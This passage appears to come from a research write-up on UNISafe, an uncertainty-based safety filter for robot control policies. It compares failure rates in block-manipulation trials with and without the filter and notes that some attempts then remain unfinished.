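where u is the same uncertainty score as in UNISafe. The resulting policy failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, though 33% and 23% of attempts then remained unfinished.

The experiment suggests that a penalty for unfamiliarity has the same weakness as a penalty for crashing. UNISafe instead rejects any action whose uncertainty is above the threshold, regardless of the reward. The experiment doesn't test robust policy improvement, because it did not require the policy to match a baseline.
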